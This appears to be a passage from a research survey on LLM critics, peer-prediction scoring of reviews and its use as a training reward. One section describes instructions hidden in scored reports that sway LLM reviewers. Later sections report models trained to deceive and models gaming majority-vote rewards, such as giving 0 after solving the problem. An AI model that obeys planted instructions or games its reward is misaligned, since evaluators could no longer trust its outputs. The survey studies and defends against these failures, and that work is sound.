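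An optimized prompt can also become outdated. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, repeatedly optimized judges that rated shopping chatbots for bias, toxicity and personalization. Partway through each run of 500 conversation turns, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad responses. For one of the three kinds of run, the table shows how much lower the error was with two ways of optimizing GPT-5.4-nano's prompt than with the original prompt.

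| Method | Before the change | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rubric | 58.0% | −12.1% | 24.9% |
| Revising the prompt, then choosing examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 27.0% |

The judge with the rewritten rubric did best before the change, then briefly did worse than it would have with the original prompt. By the end of the runs, all twelve combinations of method and model again beat the original prompt. No method was best for both models.

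In peer prediction, reviewers are likely to write differently once they know how the center scores them, so a prompt tuned on old reviews may fail when payments begin. Kleinkop and colleagues relied on immediate human ratings to correct their judges. Without human ratings, a critic's designer can still build new matched and mismatched pairs from each batch of reviews and measure the score again.

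Changing the model may matter more than changing the prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models as judges of whether an answer matched a known correct one. Average accuracy was 96.5 percent and hardly depended on the prompt, though this figure may be too high because most of the labels came from the judges' own majority vote. Detailed prompts lowered the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer by 28.9 percentage points, while switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points. Comparisons of critic prompts should therefore include more than one model.

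### Tuning the scoring rule instead

A designer can also keep the same prompts and change how the answers are converted into a score. Lu and colleagues do this in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025), which builds on Wu and Hartline's method for homework reviews. Wu and Hartline's rule either gives equal weight to all the points on which it compares student and instructor or uses only one of them.

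The tuned rule has six adjustable numbers per point, one for each combination of the student's position (positive, negative or silent) and the instructor's verdict (positive or negative). An optimizer chooses them to minimize the average squared difference between the rule's scores and the instructor's, subject to constraints that keep the rule proper. Because the problem is convex, any local optimum is also a global one, and standard methods can find it.

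Lu and colleagues tested this on 516 student reviews for 22 assignments in two algorithms courses. The instructor had scored each review from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Squared error | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned rule | 1.730 | 0.717 | 0.622 |
| Same score for every review | 3.741 | – | – |
| Original rule, average of all points | 9.541 | 0.294 | 0.301 |
| Original rule, one point only | 18.360 | 0.213 | 0.207 |

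The original rule's errors are large partly because nobody had fitted it to the scale of the instructor's scores. The correlations are a fairer comparison, and they also favor the tuned rule. The learned numbers look sensible in the paper's example, where the correctness of the algorithm strongly affects the score and the clarity of the presentation hardly affects it.

These results probably overstate how well the rule would work on new reviews. The prompt produces 10 to 12 points per assignment, so each rule has 60 to 72 adjustable numbers, and an assignment has only about 23 reviews on average. The constraints limit how much these numbers can vary, but Lu and colleagues describe no test on reviews left out of the optimization.

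The rule also depends on the model reading each review correctly. The prompt for this step includes an instruction to avoid "Neither" whenever possible, which may lead the model to record an opinion where a student gave none. The guarantee of honesty still holds with some misreading, but only if the model reverses a student's position less than half the time.

Instructors needn't score every review by hand, because the rule can be tuned to an LLM judge's scores instead. When Lu and colleagues did this, the rule's scores had a linear correlation of 0.705 with the judge's. The judge alone would be open to manipulation, but the tuned rule approximates the judge's scores within constraints that make honesty optimal. However, the judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.554 with the instructor's, so the rule also reproduces some of the judge's mistakes.

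An editor who has only peer reports can't use this method. Xu and colleagues leave to future work the problem of tuning a score for peer reports to agree with human ratings while keeping it resistant to manipulation.

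## How can a prompt make a model write a more informative evaluation of its own?

A model can write a review instead of scoring one, and an editor would want that review to tell readers more than they could learn from the abstract. Researchers have measured this mainly by how well the model's review predicts a human review of the same paper and by how many planted errors the model finds.

### Scoring a model's review with GEM

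GEM, short for Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, takes the first approach. Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. If x is the model's review and y a human review, the score is

GEM(x, y) = log P(ŷ | x̂) − log P(ŷ)

where the hats mark preprocessed text. A variant, GEM-S, adds the abstract θ to both terms:

GEM-S(x, y, θ) = log P(ŷ | x̂, θ) − log P(ŷ | θ)

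Suppose the human reviewer criticizes the baselines, and the model's review raises the probability of that criticism from 0.05 to 0.2. GEM then rises by log 4, or 1.39 nats. If the abstract alone raises the probability to 0.1 and the review then raises it to 0.2, GEM-S rises by only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

The preprocessing prompt is nearly the same as GPPM's and also strips out details of the paper's content. As a result, GEM mostly measures which judgments a model makes and captures little of how well it supports them. For example, a model told to support every criticism with evidence might name the faulty equation, while a model without that instruction might just call the proof unclear. Preprocessing can reduce both criticisms to the same line, so they get the same score.

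Xu and colleagues compared GEM with a GPT-4o judge that read the paper and rated each review's understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. The table shows how scores changed, in standard deviations, when the researchers altered human reviews of ICLR 2023 papers.

| Change to the human review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rephrases it | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
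| Llama 3.1 rephrases it | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Empty introductory sentences pad each section | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| A review written from the abstract replaces it | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |

In the last row, GPT-4o preferred reviews by a model that had never seen the paper, so it is risky to choose a writing prompt by asking an LLM judge. GEM is safer, but it also had some failures in the 2026 comparison.

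### What the 2024 rankings showed

Xu and colleagues used these scores to build GRE-bench, a benchmark in which 20 models reviewed ICLR 2023 papers. Every model received the same prompt, which asked for a summary, at least four reasons to accept the paper, at least four to reject it, evidence for each reason, and open questions. These are some of the results, with Llama 3.1 70B computing the probabilities.

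| Model | GEM | GEM-S with the abstract | GEM-S with the abstract and the paper's own stated strengths and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.77 | 11.52 | 5.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22.76 | 9.61 | 4.47 |
| GPT-4o | 20.08 | 7.62 | 2.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.28 | 6.31 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.74 | 7.60 | 2.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.28 | 7.23 | 1.94 |

Larger models usually scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. But Llama 3.1 8B nearly matched GPT-4o once the abstract was in the prompt, and GPT-3.5 Turbo beat DeepSeek-R1 on plain GEM. Claude 3 Opus lost 77 percent of its score when the synopsis included the paper's own account of its strengths and weaknesses, so most of what its reviews shared with human reviews was already in that account.

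The scores are better for ranking models than for measuring information. Claude 3 Opus scored 60.94 when Llama 3.1 8B computed the probabilities instead, but the two versions of the benchmark ranked the models similarly (a correlation of 0.93). The method also requires human reviews. Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-4o might unfairly come first if it wrote all the reference reviews.

All of these models now have much stronger successors, so the ranking is of historical interest. It also doesn't show how a prompt's wording affects the evaluation, because the prompt never changed. Later benchmarks use other measures. *ReviewGrounder* (2026) scores generated reviews against criteria derived from human reviews of the same paper, while *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) plants errors in papers and compares review systems built on six models.

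### Telling the model what to check

The most detailed comparison of prompts for writing evaluations also uses planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. The errors were misrepresented citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as a conclusion that contradicts the abstract.

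The shortest prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report "as if you were a journal referee". A 471-word prompt listed the four types of error with a brief example of each. The longest prompt was 978 lines long and explained how to look for these errors. The table gives the percentage of errors found. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, and here it used Claude Opus 4.7.

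| Reviewer | Astrophysics: one sentence | Astrophysics: short list | Astrophysics: full instructions | Machine learning: one sentence | Machine learning: short list | Machine learning: full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 52.5 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 65.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 20.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 48.9 | 51.1 |
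| Claude Code | 28.8 | 53.1 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

The short list accounts for most of the improvement in nearly every row. The main exception is Gemini on astrophysics, where the full instructions added another 16.4 points. GPT-5.5 found fewer astrophysics errors with the full instructions than with the list.

The prompt's wording also affected whether the agent used its tools. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code wrote 21 multi-line Python scripts when given the full instructions and none when given the single sentence. It could have fetched cited papers but didn't in either case.

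The prompts list the same four types of error that the researchers planted, so these gains show that naming a type of error helps a model find it, but not that the review improves in other respects. The full instructions roughly halved the number of comments on general issues. When the researchers checked reviews of the unaltered papers, only 3 percent of these general comments were false, compared with 30 percent of comments on mathematics in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Telling a model to check the mathematics therefore steers it towards the type of comment it most often gets wrong.

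The false-alarm rate can also be misleading on its own. GPT-5.5 made 12 false claims among 131 about the unaltered machine learning papers when given the single sentence, and 9 among 69 when given the full instructions. The rate rose from 9 to 13 percent, even though authors would have had fewer false claims to answer.

A much shorter instruction can also help. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 55 ICLR 2026 submissions containing 145 planted errors. Telling the models to check the abstract's numbers against the results, and the text against the figures, raised the detection rate from 12.1 to 22.2 percent. Alharbi used this instruction only on papers with planted errors, so the experiment can't measure how many false alarms it causes.

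Telling a model to state what it can't see worked less well. The review form instructed the models to write "not assessable" when they had no figures, but half of the reviews based on text alone still described figures.

Models also report more flaws in tasks other than reviewing when a prompt tells them to look. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), GPT-4.1 reported the false premise in 28.2 percent of flawed problems without an explicit instruction to check for one, and in 73.2 percent with it. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 11.0 to 57.4 percent. So a model that doesn't mention a flaw may still be able to find it when asked.

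### Evidence, tone and persona

Other instructions clearly change how a review looks, but it is harder to tell whether they make it more informative. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus et al., 2026) compares two prompts, "extended" and "guidelines", using five models' reviews of 1,000 papers. Reviews written with the extended prompt referred to figures, sections, equations and similar elements 1.2 to 5.5 times as often as those written with the guidelines prompt, depending on the model. They were also 8 to 40 percent longer, which might account for the smallest increases.

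The number of such references is only a rough measure of specificity. Among generated reviews, it correlated at 0.393 with the ratings of a model trained on human judgments of reviews. "The argument in Section 3 is unconvincing" contains a reference but gives the authors little information, and a prompt that requires section numbers may produce many sentences like it.

Telling a model to avoid boilerplate has less visible effects. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) added instructions to avoid stock criticisms and other typical traits of model-written reviews, but the two best detectors of machine-written text recognized the reviews almost as well as they did without the instructions. The reviews could still have become more informative, because detectors may respond to vocabulary.

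Instructions about tone mainly change the verdict. In *Gen-Review* (2025), prompts for positive or negative reviews moved the ratings in the requested direction, and reviews from a neutral prompt leaned positive. Asking for a harsh review may help correct that bias, but a lower rating doesn't mean the model found more faults.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) suggests that the general description of the task matters less than an explicit instruction about what to value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated papers rewritten in native or non-native English, and the difference had no significant effect on its ratings, even when the researchers removed the review criteria, the explanation of the rating scale and other parts of the prompt. When they told the model to give substantial weight to style, it clearly favored native writing. This experiment measured the ratings but not the content of the reviews.

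There is little evidence on personas. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found that combining a role with instructions produced the best reviews of computer code, but judged them by format, actionability, tone and fit with their purpose. Zubeldia and colleagues' one-sentence prompt also assigns the role of a journal referee, and with it Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 11 to 12 percent of the errors. They tested no version without the role, so the role's effect is unknown.

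### How many points should the model make?

Mutual information gives a writer no reason to stop. If Z stands for extra remarks added to a review X, then

I(X, Z; Y) = I(X; Y) + I(Z; Y | X) ≥ I(X; Y)

With a perfect scoring model, extra remarks can't lower the average score, even if some are false, and a few may raise it by happening to match the human review. A designer who uses this score to choose a prompt therefore has to count invented criticisms separately.

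OpenAI met this problem in 2024 when it trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that writes comments on errors in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain trivial complaints and invented bugs. They controlled the balance with a search procedure instead of the prompt's wording. For each piece of code, the procedure produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

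quality score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

A model trained on human ratings produces the quality score, and each quoted passage has a comment attached. Suppose one critique has a quality score of 2.0 and three passages, and a second has 1.4 and five. With a modifier of 0.2 per passage, the first critique scores higher, 2.6 to 2.4. With a modifier of 0.4, the second scores higher, 3.4 to 3.2.

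McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones would be best for training other models. People who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and included fewer invented ones. Human checking therefore improved the trade-off, while changing the length of the comments did not.

Newer models show part of the same pattern. In Żurawicki and colleagues' data, GPT-5 listed an average of 10.2 weaknesses per paper and covered 93 percent of the weaknesses human reviewers noted, while DeepSeek-V3 listed 4.3 and covered 70 percent. Differences in ability may explain some of this gap, and the coverage figures don't show how many of the additional points were wrong.

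A criticism that no human reviewer made can still be valid. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 criticisms from its own system that matched none of the limitations on a reference list. Of these, 40 percent were correct but more specific than the list, 27 percent were plausibly valid, and 13 percent were factually wrong. Most of the rest repeated limitations that the reviewed paper already stated. GEM also undervalues valid criticisms that reviewers didn't make, because it gives a criticism little credit if it doesn't help predict what the human reviewer wrote.

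A prompt can also impose a strict limit. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, used one for a model that advises an agent on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. The prompt includes these rules:

- Give at most one or two brief, high-level suggestions.
- Point out only problems and how to fix them, without praise.
- Describe general behavior, without referring to specific text in the agent's replies.
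- Answer "none" if the agent already has a perfect score.

These rules suit an agent about to retry the task. The ban on specific text would suit a paper review poorly, because authors need to know which claim or equation is wrong.

Li and colleagues measured a critique by how much it helped its reader. If the agent's score was s before the advice and s′ after it, the model that wrote the advice earned

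reward = ln [ (1.1 − s) / (1.1 − s′) ]

The formula favors advice that fixes the last remaining problems. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.288, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.051. Late in training, a second attempt on the shopping task gained 7.54 points with advice and 0.23 without it.

The critiques also became more specific during training. On the shopping task, the share that identified a precise error or decision rose from 13 to 42 percent. Li and colleagues varied the training and the reward but not the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompt's limit on suggestions or its ban on praise helped.

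### The missing comparison

None of these studies changes one instruction at a time and measures how much the resulting reviews share with human ones. Robertson and Koyejo came close when they scored texts written under about 30 instructions, but they wanted to test critics, and many of their instructions asked for bad texts. We therefore do not know whether a limit on points, a ban on praise, a persona or a demand for evidence makes a review more informative in GEM's sense.

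A good first test would be to replace "at least 4" with "at most 2" in GRE-bench's writing prompt, leave the rest unchanged, and have the same model review the same papers with both versions. GEM-S would show which version's reviews share more information with human reviews, beyond what the abstract provides. Xu and colleagues used 300 papers, and their 95 percent interval for the effect of abstract-only reviews was about ±0.07 standard deviations, so a test of that size could easily miss a smaller effect of wording.

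The designer would also need papers with planted errors and unaltered papers to see whether the extra points are real. A prompt that demands evidence needs another test, because GEM's preprocessing removes most of that evidence before scoring. Human readers could check whether each cited passage supports the criticism.

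## Which failures can better wording not fix?

Even a critic that measured shared information without error would sometimes reward the wrong author, because peers can make the same mistake and authors can increase shared information without doing useful work. A designer has to address these problems through the task rules, the choice of peers, or outside checks.

### When most peers make the same mistake

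Suppose half of the proofs an editor receives are flawed. Most reviewers treat a certain unfamiliar technique as a sign of a flaw. Half of the proofs use the technique, and this rule gives the right verdict on 60 percent of all proofs. Each of these reviewers misapplies the rule at random on one proof in ten. A few reviewers check the proof instead and are always right. The critic compares verdicts perfectly, and verdicts on different proofs agree half the time.

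| Reviewer | Peer | Agreement on the same paper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the rule of thumb | Uses the rule of thumb | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Checks the proof | Uses the rule of thumb | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Checks the proof | Checks the proof | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Reviewers who use the rule are right about only 58 percent of papers, yet when they are scored against one another, they score four times as much as a reviewer who is always right. Checking the proof gives a higher score only if more than 36 percent of peers also check it, even before counting the extra work. Rewording the question wouldn't help, because the critic has made no mistake. Robertson and Koyejo therefore advise against ranking authors by shared information alone.

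Like GEM, any score based on shared information undervalues correct points that no peer noticed. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) expresses this limit as an inequality. If X is the item and two reports Y₁ and Y₂ are independent given X, then

I(Y₁; Y₂) ≤ I(X; Y₁)

The score can therefore fall short of what a report reveals about the item.

Qiu and colleagues found that the link between scores and correctness depends heavily on the subject. Average peer prediction scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Widespread misconceptions would produce a negative correlation, though other causes could too. A larger scoring model didn't help. For single answers, the correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter scoring model and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

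One remedy is to ask for the popular answer separately. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) uses the question of which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. An expert who expects this can report Maine and add that less informed people will say Florida. The expert then earns the reward for predicting the crowd without hiding the right answer. But the expert is rewarded for the right answer only if another expert also gives it, so an editor who may have just one expert needs some items with verified answers.

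### Adding details nobody needs

The data processing inequality applies to authors who rework what they already know. But an author who goes back to the paper and copies out dataset names, section titles and parameter settings gets new information from it, so the shared information can really increase.

Suppose the critic checks a review against four statements from a peer's review. Two describe the paper's datasets and methods, and two criticize its argument. A review that only copies out the datasets and methods supports half of these matched statements and perhaps none of the mismatched ones. It would then score 0.5 without making any judgment.

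Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that they did not test authors who deliberately pile up such details. TVD-MI can't exceed 1, which limits how much padding can raise a score, but a padded review may still score higher than a better one. They suggest task-specific constraints, richer critics and separate quality checks.

A limit on the number of points forces the author to drop one point to add another. The limit isn't enough by itself, because a dataset's name may be more likely to appear in the peer's review than any particular criticism. The designer should also remove purely descriptive statements from the peer's list before scoring. That still leaves trivial criticisms, such as a list of typos, so the task rules have to state which kinds of criticism count.

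### Agreeing on something cheap

The two reviewers in the earlier example call papers good or bad and agree 80 percent of the time when they read carefully. Suppose they instead call a paper good whenever its title has an even number of letters, which is true of half the papers. They then always agree, which raises their TVD-MI from 0.3 to 0.5 and their average log score from −0.500 to −0.223. If one reviewer starts reading carefully while the other keeps counting letters, that reviewer's average log score drops to −0.916, so neither has a reason to change alone.

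Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that this problem is general. They consider any mechanism that pays people based only on their reports, works for any group of at least three and needs no prior knowledge of how the reports are distributed. For every such mechanism, there are situations in which everyone would be better off if they all reported something easy to observe instead of a careful judgment.

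The proof considers an effortless observation that has the same distribution across people as their careful judgments. The mechanism's payments depend only on the reports, so it pays the same for both. Since careful judgment takes effort, everyone prefers to report the effortless observation. The theorem doesn't strictly cover a scoring model that has information about what honest reviews look like. But the log scores in the title example are computed from the true distribution of honest verdicts, so this information doesn't prevent coordination by itself.

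Kong and Schoenebeck reply that a designer who can identify the observations that take little effort can pay graders little for them. In their example, graders can look at an essay's length, its writing or its quality, and anyone who judges quality also learns the other two. The table shows how much information, in nats, a grader's observations share with a careful peer's. The last column counts only the information that the grader's observations give about the peer's judgment of quality and that the peer's observations of length and writing don't already provide.

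| The grader observes | All shared information | Quality only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.6931 | 0 |
| Length and writing | 0.9190 | 0.0041 |
| Length, writing and quality | 0.9305 | 0.0115 |

If the mechanism pays for all shared information at one rate, judging quality raises a grader's pay by only about 1 percent. Kong and Schoenebeck instead pay separately for each level of information. In their example, judging the writing takes an efficient grader 2 units of effort and judging quality takes 5. They pay about 424 units per nat for quality, 0.56 for writing and almost nothing for length. A grader who judges quality earns about 5.0 and breaks even, while one who stops at the writing earns about 1.9, slightly less than the effort spent.

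GSPPM uses the same idea when it includes an abstract in the prompt. But the critic would have to be very accurate, because at the high rate of 424 units per nat, an error of 0.01 nats changes the payment by 4.2 units, nearly the entire reward for careful work. The designer must also know the low-effort observations or learn them from many tasks, and few designers would think of one like the number of letters in a title.

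Spot checks don't require such a list. A trusted grader evaluates a random sample of items, and reviewers earn more if their reports on those items agree with the grader's. Gao and colleagues pay a constant amount for all other reports. If careful reading costs $20 and raises the expected payment for a checked report by $100, checking one report in five is enough to cover the cost of reading.

Adding peer prediction to the spot checks can increase the number of checks needed. Suppose unchecked reports earn a peer prediction payment, and a reviewer who reads carefully while everyone else counts letters loses $30 of it. The checks must also make up for this loss, so an editor who wants to draw reviewers away from counting letters must check about 38 percent of reports. Gao and colleagues show that, under plausible conditions, none of the general peer prediction mechanisms they reviewed reduces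 the number of checks needed to make honesty the most attractive arrangement for everyone.

The comparison ignores the cost of the rewards, which makes sense for grades or badges but less so for money. Constant pay also gives an editor no way to rank the unchecked reviews. An editor who needs a ranking could still get one from a critic and base most of the payment on the spot checks.

### Reports from similar models

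Reviewers who paste a paper into the same chatbot also share an observation that takes little effort to get, and it is much more detailed than the length of the title. Their reviews can contain the same specific criticisms, including the same misreading of a proof, even if they don't know that others are using the chatbot.

Using different models helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one-third by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies, so using better models may make the problem worse.

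*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found similar patterns. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. If n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them reduces noise as much as averaging

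n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

Some habits that two models share do no harm, such as always opening with the same phrase, because they appear in matched and mismatched pairs alike and cancel out. This works only if the same reviewers write both kinds of pair, so a designer shouldn't use model-written reviews for the matched pairs and human reviews for the mismatched ones. Shared mistakes that depend on the paper don't cancel, because both models make them on one paper and not on the next.

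The best available remedy is to compare each report with those of peers who work differently, such as human specialists, and to exclude peers that use the same model family. An editor could also have a common chatbot review the paper and treat its review as information that takes little effort to get, as Kong and Schoenebeck treat an essay's length. Reports would then earn little credit for repeating the chatbot's points, but they would also lose credit for valid points that the chatbot also found. Spot checks should not rely on another model alone, since it may make the same mistake.

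### Instructions hidden in reports

A scored text can contain instructions to the model that evaluates it, and such text strongly influenced all the LLM reviewers tested in *Beyond Imitation* (2026). Subtracting the score for mismatched pairs should reduce the effect, because an instruction that makes the critic answer yes to everything raises the matched and mismatched scores equally. Scores based on token probabilities don't require a verdict from the model, though the instruction may still shift the probabilities. A separate model can remove the instruction by first turning each report into a list of judgments, unless that model follows the instruction. A designer should test these protections with planted instructions before paying anyone.

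### When the score becomes a training reward

Human reviewers may learn to exploit a score over several rounds of review. A model in training can produce thousands of answers, and each update makes the rewarded ones more likely.

In the most encouraging result, Qiu and colleagues restored most of the truthfulness of a model fine-tuned to deceive. To create the training data, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer each question, with one copy instructed to deceive. They then trained the model on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's verdicts.

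The conditions were favorable because three of the four authors had no instruction to deceive, and the researchers fixed the pairs before training, so the model couldn't search for new answers that the score overrates. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four authors were deceptive. A model with 0.36 billion parameters still scored honest answers higher with two deceptive authors, but its results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues prove that larger, more varied groups help when participants hold different beliefs, but their theorems don't cover collusion.

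Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, use peer prediction to decide how strongly to train on each answer. Several models answer a question x in random order, each seeing the earlier answers. The last answer, y_N, serves as the group's answer. For every earlier answer yᵢ, the model that wrote it computes rᵢ, the PMI between yᵢ and y_N given x, and converts it into a weight:

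weightᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(rᵢ / 3))

An answer's weight is 0.50 at a PMI of 0 nats, 0.27 at 3 nats and 0.73 at −3 nats. Each model then trains on its own answer with this weight, except the last, which trains at full weight.

The table gives average accuracy in percent for Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In ordinary self-training, each model learns from its own answers without the peer-based weights. In majority-vote training, it learns from an answer that matches the most common result.

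| Dataset | Before | Ordinary self-training | Majority-vote training | Peer-predictive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq (systems of equations) | 15.6 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 18.6 |
| MATH-500-Numeric | 26.0 | 26.6 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| MultiArith (word problems) | 64.5 | 64.7 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Accuracy improved for every model on every dataset, and the gains leveled off over five rounds of training. The models trained on the questions they were later tested on, though without the answers. Feng and colleagues leave tests on new questions to future work.

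It is unclear why the method works. Under the printed formula, each model learns to repeat its own answer, most strongly when that answer predicts the group's answer worst, although Feng and colleagues describe the weights as correcting answers that disagree with the group. Training may still pass on something from a model's peers, because most models see earlier answers before writing their own. The results are therefore not evidence that rewarding a high peer prediction score improves a model.

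A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. Before training, a majority vote of the three models solved 25.8 percent of the MATH-500 problems, while Qwen2.5-1.5B alone solved 32.6 percent.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards several evaluating models for agreeing with one another. The model that writes the answers is rewarded for satisfying the majority of them, so it is trained toward any mistake the evaluators share.

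Research on majority-vote rewards shows how such training can fail. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model's accuracy rose, then collapsed as its reward jumped, because it had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that worked out the correct results for a chemistry problem and a physics problem but gave 0 as its final answer to both. It earned the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

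A critic that subtracts the score for mismatched pairs would not reward a model for always answering 0, because 0 matches the answers to other questions just as well. It would still reward a model for always answering with the first number in the question, because that number changes from question to question and every copy of the model can find it without solving anything.

Subtraction doesn't stop popular mistakes from becoming more common either. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how a wrong majority answer earns a reward, becomes more frequent and then wins by a larger margin. Wrong majorities were much more common on harder questions, where training without known answers would be most useful. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), a model trained on its own majority answers about charts became more likely to repeat wrong answers on chart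 types where the majority had been wrong from the start.

*Tool Verification* gives more weight to answers that pass an outside check. Reviews can rarely be checked automatically, but a designer can set aside papers with known errors and test the model on them throughout training. If the peer prediction score keeps rising while the model finds fewer of those errors, the designer should stop training and return to an earlier version of the model.
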